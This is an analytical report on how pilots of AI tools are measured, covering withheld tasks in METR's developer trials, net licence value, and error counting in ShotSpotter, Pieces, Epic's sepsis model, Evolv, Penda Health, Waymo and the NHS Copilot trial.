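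Those who did take part could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, even if it randomises the remaining tasks correctly.

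Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks completed without AI were easier than those completed with it, which would again make AI look less useful.

METR therefore regards the time savings it measured as a likely lower bound. This is uncertain because the programmers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and in METR's first trial such expectations were badly wrong. A reanalysis posted to an online forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much the missing people and tasks could matter. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups. The analyst did not offer 20% as a best guess.

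METR is reconsidering the design. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop participants from holding any back, but the researchers' choice of task would then largely determine the result, as it did in GitHub's JavaScript experiment. METR could instead randomise people rather than tasks, so that each programmer works either always or never with AI. Participants couldn't hold back individual tasks under this design either, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to keep using surveys and records of how programmers work with AI, which don't require anyone to give it up.

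An employer running a pilot has the advantage of being able to see the work that staff keep out of the trial, so it can use the non-response formula again. If the withheld tasks would take 20% of all working hours by hand, and the trial finds a 10% saving on the rest, a 50% saving on the withheld work would make the overall saving (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 18%. No saving on the withheld work would make it 8%.

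## Counting time saved instead of work done

A pilot can time the right tasks with the right people and still not show that a tool is worth buying. Saving time matters only if it leads to a result like more letters answered, better letters, a smaller wage bill or staff who are less tired. Most pilots don't measure these results.

### From a saved minute to a benefit

A case worker who drafts a letter faster with AI still has to check it, and checking can take all the time saved. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI in the British justice system for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. It includes an evaluation by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) of a tool that wrote witness statements for Hertfordshire police. The tool didn't shorten calls or reports, because staff had to correct rambling narratives, invented details and an overly formal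 style.

The tool can also create work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect. Even among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% had extra work because of them. Across all workplaces, about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or complying with rules on AI use, and another quarter involved fitting AI into the organisation's work.

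Some of this work falls on people who don't use the tool. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring their students' use. A pilot that surveys only a tool's users would miss this work.

How people use the remaining time also matters. In Denmark, 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks, but the survey doesn't show how valuable those tasks were. Bruff and Groves (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff about AI note-takers. Some said assessments had become longer and more detailed, which used up the time saved. Their colleague Parker (2026) reports in *Measuring up* that some managers hinted at raising caseloads instead. That would increase output, unless the extra pressure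 made social workers quit or check less carefully.

Faster work at one stage may not increase output. If a manager can sign off only 100 letters a day and a drafting tool lets staff write 120, the office still sends 100 and the rest wait for sign-off. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence of improved productivity, but it had collected little data that could have shown an improvement.

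Four evaluations that Sargeant describes got different distances along this chain:

| Tool | Who reported the results | Furthest point measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, for lawyers | RSGI, commissioned by Harvey | Users' estimates of time saved |
| Magic Notes, for social workers | Unity Insights, in work the vendor commissioned | Reports submitted 2 to 3.5 days sooner |
| Asylum case summaries and policy search | Home Office, the customer | Quality of a sample of decisions |
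| Caddy, for Citizens Advice | i.AI, a government AI unit | Advisers' accounts of whether they had resolved the client's problem |

Home Office caseworkers reported reading interview transcripts 23 minutes faster with AI summaries, and a check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the summaries. But specialists had reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. In a full rollout, the Home Office would have to keep paying for that review or let caseworkers see the faulty summaries. Caddy's evaluation came closest to measuring a benefit to the public, although it relied on responses from advisers rather than clients.

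### What a licence is worth

The steps fit into one calculation:

net value = (time saved − checking − colleagues' corrections) × share put to use × value of an hour − costs

Every value in the example below is an assumption. It covers one user over 220 working days.

| Step | Assumed value | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting time saved | 20 minutes a day | 73 hours a year |
| User's checking | 6 minutes a day | 51 hours |
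| Colleagues' corrections | 4 minutes a day | 37 hours |
| Share of freed time put to use | 50% | 18 hours |
| Value of an hour's work | $40 | $733 |
| Licence price | $360 a year | $373 |
| Training and support | $100 a year | $273 |

A pilot that subtracted only the licence price from the first row would report a net value of $2,573, more than nine times as much. The employer would lose $93 a year on each licence if either staff put only a quarter of the freed time to use or checking took 11 minutes instead of six.

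The total cost in the example is not excessive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the median small American firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. Those figures count employees without a licence, so the cost per user is probably higher.

The share of saved time that is put to use is the hardest value to measure and the easiest to leave out. Saving ten minutes a day for each of 40 case workers frees 400 minutes, nearly one person's working day. But the office can't employ one fewer person unless it reorganises the work, because each of the 40 has only ten spare minutes, perhaps in several pieces. The claim that Copilot could give 1,130 civil servants a year back has the same problem.

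### Usage, satisfaction and recommendations

Many pilots report how often people used the tool, whether they liked it and whether they would recommend it. High usage can mean that a tool is useful, but someone who needs five attempts to get a usable answer generates more activity than someone who succeeds at once. Usage also rises with promotion. In Denmark, 7% of workers used chatbots daily where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with 28% where employers encouraged their use and provided both a chatbot and training. Pilots usually offer encouragement, access and training, so their usage figures partly reflect that support.

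Satisfied users judge what the tool does for them. They may never see a colleague's corrections, and they can't judge their letters on behalf of the people who receive them. Their answers also depend on how the evaluator asks. In Chien and Kim's (2025) 91-person pilot in American legal aid, 90% of participants reported some productivity gain, but only 25% reported a medium or significant one. Three-quarters intended to keep using AI, yet more than 70% were at least as worried about the technology as before.

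Vendors can easily supply usage figures because their servers already record every log-in and request, and one dashboard works for every customer. The number of letters answered correctly is in the customer's own records, which the vendor often can't see, and every office defines a finished case differently. Vendors also have a commercial reason to watch usage, since customers are unlikely to renew licences that nobody uses. Buyers should look at usage too, but only to find out whether a benefit is possible.

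Harvey's study shows how these figures can be treated as measures of value. RSGI surveyed 40 law firms and company legal departments and found they judged Harvey's value mainly by how many people used it and how much they used it. The study estimated that the heaviest users in law firms saved 36.9 hours a month, but the estimates had no comparison group. It also reported that cost savings were "still yet to be measured".

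### Two reviews of public services

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims about AI and productivity in the British public sector. They found some gains, some losses and a wide range of estimates. Parker lists the main criticisms. Most studies measured time or cost without showing how either led to better services. Few followed a pilot's users afterwards or counted the technology's lifetime cost. AI companies shaped much of the research, and positive figures got the headlines.

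The briefing also criticised a method that doesn't need a pilot. Researchers use a database to split jobs into tasks, then ask an AI model which tasks AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does the job. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports the briefing's warning that new tools in the civil service automate these estimates, which would spread any flaw in the method.

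Deshmukh and Davies recommend publishing ranges instead of single figures, and measuring errors, service quality and fair access alongside time. They want researchers to check self-reports against observed work and ask workers to review forecasts of automation. They also advise against assuming that a result from one organisation will hold in another. The briefing assesses other people's methods, so it doesn't show that the true gains are small.

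It had little immediate effect on the government's language. Two weeks later a minister answered a question in the House of Lords by citing "up to £45 billion per year in potential gains" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026), giving only the top of a range.

Sargeant's review, published in July 2026, found 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, of which 27 were already live. Only seven had a public evaluation. Government bodies led three of these evaluations, academics did three and a vendor commissioned one. Of the other 38 tools, one had an evaluation in progress and 37 had no public evaluation. Some of the 38 may have had unpublished internal evaluations.

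Published studies measured speed far more often than fairness. Sargeant found no study in a British justice setting of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. A tribunal could therefore clear cases faster while people with poor English lost more often, and the usual measures would show only the faster clearance. A trial that is randomly assigning people to use Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice, may do better. The researchers expect results in spring 2027.

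The two reviews aren't fully independent. Nuffield founded the Ada Lovelace Institute and helps fund it, and Sargeant draws on the institute's interviews with social workers. But anyone can check the count of evaluations against the list of tools in Sargeant's report.

### Pay, hours and sales

If AI makes workers much more productive, their pay might rise or their hours fall. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Neither the Danish government nor a chatbot vendor was using the study to sell a product.

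Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After adjusting for that, the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. The one visible change was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation.

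The study leaves open whether chatbots raised output, because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Employers could have got more or better work from the same staff for the same pay. The researchers suggest that workers may have overestimated how much time they saved, or may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier. The findings count against business cases that assume saved hours will lower the wage bill. They cover chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than current models.

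Surveys of executives come closer to measuring output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three.

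Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives about productivity in two ways. The executives estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly, and also its effects on revenue and on employment, from which the researchers calculated an implied figure:

implied productivity growth ≈ revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For 2025, executives' direct answers averaged 1.8%, according to Fortune (2026), while the implied gain was about 0.6%, so two-thirds of the reported gain had not shown up in revenue per worker. Fortune wrote that the lower figure came from "actual revenue and employment data", but according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, it comes from changes that the firms themselves attributed to AI. The comparison therefore shows that executives' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is right.

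### Benefits that come late or go uncounted

John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune that finance chiefs might simply be optimistic, but thought the main reason for the gap was that firms that invested in late 2025 had not finished introducing AI or adjusting their prices. Economists have seen similar delays with earlier technologies, including computers. Firms first spend time on training and reorganisation, so productivity stalls or dips before it rises, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. The new tasks in Denmark, many of which involve fitting AI into existing work, are consistent with the early part of such a curve.

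Graham infers a one-year delay because the gain reported for 2025 matches the implied gain for 2026. But the same executives forecast the 2026 figure around the end of 2025, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to catch up. A later survey can test whether it did. A vendor may be right that the benefits will come after a three-month pilot ends, but the buyer then has only a forecast and should measure again after a year.

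The stronger objection to counting output is that it misses some benefits. Parker notes that social workers hoped to spend time saved on paperwork with the people they support, which could improve care without increasing the number of cases. A legal chatbot that answers at midnight in several languages may help people who would never have contacted an adviser, and a count of cases per adviser would leave them out. Staff who find their work less tedious may also stay longer, which saves the employer the cost of replacing them.

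In a randomised trial that Sargeant summarises, Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) gave 137 law students six legal tasks with or without AI tools. They graded the work as well as timing it, and found that the tools improved quality on at least four tasks. A pilot that recorded only time would have missed this benefit. The letter-writing office could count correct replies per hour of everyone's time, including the time spent checking. It could also track how long the public waits, how many people write again because the first answer didn't help, and how many staff resign.

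## Counting errors and harm

To count correct replies, someone has to find the incorrect ones. A letter that gives the wrong deadline for an appeal looks like any other letter until the recipient misses the deadline, and even then the recipient may not complain. If a pilot counts only complaints, its error rate depends on how closely people read the letters as well as on how often the tool is wrong. The Department for Business and Trade asked Copilot users about hallucinations (statements the AI had made up), but they could report only those they had noticed.

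### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. When the sensors pick up a bang, software discards sounds that are clearly not gunshots and locates the rest. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police. Cities buy this as a continuing service rather than a pilot, but a pilot that relied on users to report errors would have the same weakness.

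ShotSpotter claimed 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%, figures "derived directly from police department reporting". Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, explains the method. A police department can report an alert it thinks was false, or a shooting the system missed or put in the wrong place. SoundThinking reviews the report and decides whether it made an error. Alerts that nobody disputes count as correct. On this basis, Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022.

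Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer, with a three-year contract worth $33 million. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined what officers found when they responded to alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, officers responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded an outcome for 41,830. They found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all responses and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

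An alert can be right even if officers find nothing. The gunman may have missed and left, and a revolver doesn't drop cartridge cases. The inspector general therefore did not call the other 90% false alarms. But SoundThinking's method counts an alert as correct unless someone disputes it, and Chicago's police never complained about alerts that turned up nothing, according to *Research Findings*, a web page by End Police Surveillance, which campaigns against the technology. With only these two methods, the true share of Chicago's alerts that came from gunfire could be almost anywhere between 10% and 97%.

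Edgeworth checked whether under-reporting had inflated the accuracy rate. It took the clients that reported the fewest problems, assumed that they had complained as often as the client at the tenth percentile, and treated all the extra complaints as valid. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this check only raises the lowest reporting rates to one that is slightly higher. If every client reported one false alert in 20, the check would not detect it, and a measured error rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 40%.

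One month of data from New York supports two very different accuracy figures. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* covers 940 alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Accuracy is 95% if only the unfounded alerts count as errors, but 13% if only the confirmed shootings count as correct. The police objected to the lower figure because later evidence might confirm a shooting, but they kept no records of how often it did.

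The city's contract with the vendor ignored false alarms altogether. It set a target of 90% for this measure:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noises)

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 105/135, or 78%. If it had also sent 105 alerts for fireworks, its score would have risen to 210/240, or 88%.

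The number of missed shootings is uncertain too, because police learn of them from emergency calls and patrols. Edgeworth cites an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported to police, and this underreporting is the main reason to buy a system like ShotSpotter. If people rarely report gunfire, they will rarely report the gunfire that ShotSpotter misses. Shootings with a victim are probably an exception.

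*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that SoundThinking largely skipped validation testing and error-rate analysis. A direct test would fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without warning the employees who listen to the sounds, and then count the alerts. Chicago may be able to run such a test. The city stopped using SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system in 2024 and is now revising its plan for a gunshot-detection pilot, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

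### How Pieces counted hallucinations

A vendor can also lower its reported error rate by narrowing the definition of an error. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. In a press release, it announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% across more than a million summaries, without defining "severe" (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A senior doctor at one of its customers cited clinicians' low edit rate, which is reassuring only if the clinicians checked the summaries carefully.

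Pieces later advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below one in 100,000, which is the same number. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces agreed to explain its performance figures more clearly and to tell customers how its products could cause harm. It paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

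Suppose a vendor's software writes 100,000 summaries and 5,000 of them contain something invented. The vendor classes 50 of those as severe and one of the 50 as critical. It can truthfully advertise an error rate of 5%, 0.05% or 0.001%.

A vendor could count every hallucination and still leave out other errors, which may be more common, by advertising only the hallucination rate. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a tool that the university's own researchers built and tested with 11 doctors over ten weeks. In feedback on 100 summaries, the doctors found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%.

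People also disagree about how severe an error is. One Stanford summary included a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the original course was complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. A doctor in the pilot thought the omission was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided it posed no risk.

The unit of counting can matter as much as the definition. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) checked 450 AI-written notes of mock consultations. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a British company that makes an AI note-taker. They found 84 major hallucinations, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is 0.6% of the 12,999 sentences, but if each was in a different note, 19% of the notes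 contained one. The rate per note is more useful because a doctor relies on the whole note.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Some harms are so rare that a pilot may not include a single one, even if reviewers check every output perfectly. Suppose each case has the same chance p of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

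(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If the letter-writing office checks 1,000 letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Its 40 case workers write about 26,400 letters a year, so a clean pilot could still mean as many as 79 seriously wrong letters a year. The true number may well be zero, but the pilot can't show that.

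Stanford's doctors reported no severe harm in the 100 summaries they rated, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year could have 300 severe cases. Stanford has since turned off its tool in anticipation of a similar one from its electronic records supplier, and the first tool's results provide little evidence about the second's safety.

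The rule assumes that reviewers would have recognised every harmful case. If they notice only half of them, the limit for 1,000 cases doubles to 0.6%, and if they notice one in ten, it rises to 3%. The rule also assumes that the pilot cases resemble those in the full rollout, which is unlikely if enthusiastic staff tried the tool on easy letters.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that these occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, as Pieces advertised. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced enough summaries, but checking them takes much more work than producing them. The same limit applies to tests of frontier models for dangerous behaviour.

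### Missed cases and false alarms

Evaluating a tool that raises alarms takes more than one accuracy figure. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real. Vendors can usually raise sensitivity by making the tool trigger more easily, but this also causes more false alarms.

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*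 gives the AUC Epic reported as 0.76 to 0.83, from studies at three sites.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They calculated an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, their figures give this breakdown:

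| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff had to look at about eight alerts to find one case. Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

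Three outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients or visits had a pooled AUC of 0.65, so bad luck alone does not explain Michigan's result. But results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for its three sites and still misleading for most of its customers.

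The results also depend on how evaluators count, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. If they keep only a patient's highest score, ten false alarms for one person count as one. An alarm after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis may count as a success.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data, whereas the first version used the same formula everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. That is a large improvement, and the 2021 results no longer fairly describe Epic's product. The new version still had a low positive predictive value and produced many alerts.

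Even a good model can raise mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. If 200 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise 160 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms will be real. A vendor that tests the same model on a group in which half the patients have sepsis will report that a much higher share of its alarms are real.

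Evolv sells scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as keys. New York City's police tested them at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024, although Evolv's chief executive had said that subways were not a good use for the product. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. False alarms made up 4.3% of scans but 91% of alarms. At the same rate per scan, a million scans would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

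The pilot couldn't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because the police did not search everyone who passed through without an alarm. Finding no guns could mean that nobody carried one or that the scanners failed to detect one. Sending officers through with hidden weapons at random times, without telling the staff on duty, would have measured the scanners' sensitivity directly.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. Its complaint cited a school where the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Evolv settled under an order that barred it from making unsupported claims about detection and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned Evolv's advertising, mainly to schools,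 and not the subway pilot.

### OpenAI and Penda Health

A study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, avoids several of these problems. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Staff of both organisations wrote *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), so the model's developer and its customer both had an interest in a good result.

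The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and randomly assigned which clinicians had AI Consult. Independent doctors then reviewed a random sample of more than 5,000 visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinicians who had the tool also all said that it improved their care, but the error review is much stronger evidence than a survey of users or a count of complaints.

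The reviewers worked from the written records, which AI Consult may have affected directly. If the tool prompts a clinician to write down a symptom they had already asked about, the record improves without any change in care. Penda also coached clinicians in using the tool, so the results include the effect of the coaching.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they weren't feeling better. The errors may still have mattered. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large study may fail to detect the benefit of fewer mistakes. But Penda and OpenAI showed only that decisions were better on paper, without showing that patients were healthier.

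The study was also too small to rule out rare harm from the tool's advice. If about half of the visits had AI Consult and none led to a serious injury, the true rate of such injuries could still be as high as roughly one in 6,600 visits, by the rule of three.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has far more data than any pilot. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo chose the method, recorded the miles and published the result.

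The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers describe in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They start with police records of crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, keep those involving ordinary passenger vehicles on similar roads, and divide their number by the estimated miles people drove there. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They then raise the human crash rate to account for crashes people don't report to the police, since Waymo has to report even minor ones.

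Adjusting the human crash rate for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but it can't explain most of the gap. Police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, according to the usual federal estimate. If the 82% reduction in injury crashes includes that adjustment, removing it cuts the human rate to 68% of its adjusted level. Waymo's rate would then be 0.18/0.68, or 26%, of the human rate, which is still 74% fewer injury crashes. For Waymo to be no safer than people, its benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold.

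Outsiders can check much of this. American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the reports, and Waymo releases data that researchers can match against them. The human crash records are also public. Outsiders have a harder time checking exactly where and when Waymo drove its miles. Even so, this is much better evidence than ShotSpotter's accuracy rate, because an injury crash is difficult to overlook and Waymo can't choose to exclude one.

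A low rate of injury crashes doesn't establish a low rate of deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on their death rate, by the rule of three, would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is close to the American average of about 1.2 for all drivers and roads. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars.

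Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that injures no one. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not count toward its injury-crash rate. A low average crash rate from mostly city driving is also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where Waymo has driven far fewer miles and crashes happen at higher speeds.

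These incidents also show a problem with treating each mile as an independent test. Human drivers make different mistakes, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault that leads one car into a closure can lead several into it on the same day. Millions of safe miles without such a closure are poor evidence of how the cars will handle one. Waymo's record supports the conclusion that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars usually drive. To judge how they handle unusual situations, a regulator needs reports of near misses and tests that recreate those situations.

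### Checking what nobody complained about

The best remedy for undercounted errors is to check a random sample of outputs, including those that nobody complained about. Suppose the letter-writing office sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters and receives 50 complaints, of which 40 are justified. Its apparent error rate is 0.4%. The manager then draws 300 of the other 9,950 letters at random, and reviewers find errors in 12 of them, or 4%. At that rate, about 398 of the letters without complaints contain errors. Adding the 40 justified complaints gives 438, an error rate of 4.4%, which is eleven times the apparent rate. A sample of 300 leaves a wide margin of error, roughly 2% to 7% for the letters without complaints, but even 2% is five times the apparent rate.

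At five minutes a letter, the check would take 25 hours. The reviewers should compare each letter with the case file, since an invented fact can look plausible to someone who reads only the letter. They should also check a sample of letters written without AI the same way, because people make mistakes too, and the tool may be worth using if it makes fewer.

Asgari and colleagues' method is a good model. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for anything important the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The results were detailed enough to compare versions of the software. One version produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, and another produced one in 25 notes. But one in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, so the better version would still need a larger test before a hospital relied on it.

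The customer should define a serious error in writing before the pilot starts, and someone other than the vendor should draw the sample. The manager can also add letters with known errors to those under review to measure how many errors the reviewers miss. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, and real errors are about as hard to spot, the estimate of 398 errors that drew no complaint rises to about 498.

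A sample for evaluating an alarm system has to include cases in which no alarm sounded. A hospital can review the records of patients whom the sepsis model never flagged, and a police department can listen to sounds that ShotSpotter dismissed. Because actual sepsis or gunfire is rare among these cases, the evaluator should check more of those that came close to triggering an alarm, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

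A random sample of a few hundred cases will usually miss a harm that happens once in 10,000. To find such rare harms, the customer also needs complaints and incident reports, and has to keep collecting them after the pilot ends. Complaints can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is.

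## Reporting, scaling up and commercial interest

Evaluators may count time and errors carefully, but the people who approve a large contract often see only one figure from that work, chosen by someone who may want the contract to go ahead.

### The NHS Copilot trial

More than 30,000 staff at 90 organisations in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) took part in a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The government's press release on the results in October 2025, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, put the potential saving at an average of 43 minutes a day "or more" per staff member, and at up to 400,000 hours a month after a full rollout. NHS England repeated the 43-minute figure in June 2026 in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, when it announced licences for 505,000 people. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot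 to 505,000 staff* valued the deal at about £120 million.

Participants estimated the 43 minutes themselves, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*. The Next Web noted that NHS England had not published its method and that nobody had independently verified the result.

Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* summarises a story about the trial's method in the magazine *Private Eye*, based on a freedom-of-information request. According to the story, the consultancy Accenture wrote the trial report, and the 43 minutes came from 86 case studies nominated by the participating organisations, though another part of the report put the number at 69. Accenture is a vendor, since it sells Copilot installation to the British government. It is unclear who paid for the report. These details deserve some caution until NHS England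 publishes the report, because Office Watch is relaying another publication's story.

If the account is right, the trial's size adds little support to the figure. There was one case study for every 350 participants, and organisations tend to nominate their successes. Suppose each hospital has ten users, who save 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45 minutes a day. The average saving is 22.5 minutes. If every hospital nominates its best user, the case studies will average 45 minutes, however many hospitals take part.

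Office Watch also reports two lower figures from Accenture's document, 33 minutes a day and four hours a month. Four hours a month is about 11 minutes per working day, close to the 12 minutes that HMRC reported after allocating licences at random. Both figures are self-reported and come from different kinds of work, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Fifteen hours or four

The government's headline saving of 43 minutes a day comes to about 15 hours a month, assuming 21 working days. At that rate, 30,000 participants would already have been saving 450,000 hours a month, more than the government's other headline figure, the saving it expected from a full rollout. Either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different groups of people.

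The government did not say how many users a full rollout would include. The October press release mentions 100,000 users, but only as the basis for an estimate that Copilot could save millions of pounds a month. If the estimate of hours saved was also based on 100,000 users, each person would save four hours a month, about a quarter of what 43 minutes a day implies. This explanation is plausible because Accenture's document also gives a figure of four hours a month.

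The government's breakdown of the hours suggests another calculation. It attributed 83,333 hours to note-taking in a million online meetings, or five minutes per meeting, and 271,000 to summarising emails. The NHS sends 10.3 million emails a month, so that is about 95 seconds per email. With a further 13,200 hours that the government did not explain, the total is about 368,000. If this is where the 400,000 came from, the government counted a saving from Copilot on every email, even though nobody needs a summary of a one-line message.

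Saving 43 minutes a day adds up to five weeks a year only for someone who works all 260 weekdays, with no holiday. That comes to 186 hours, or five weeks of 37.5 hours. Someone who works 220 days a year would save 158 hours, a little over four weeks.

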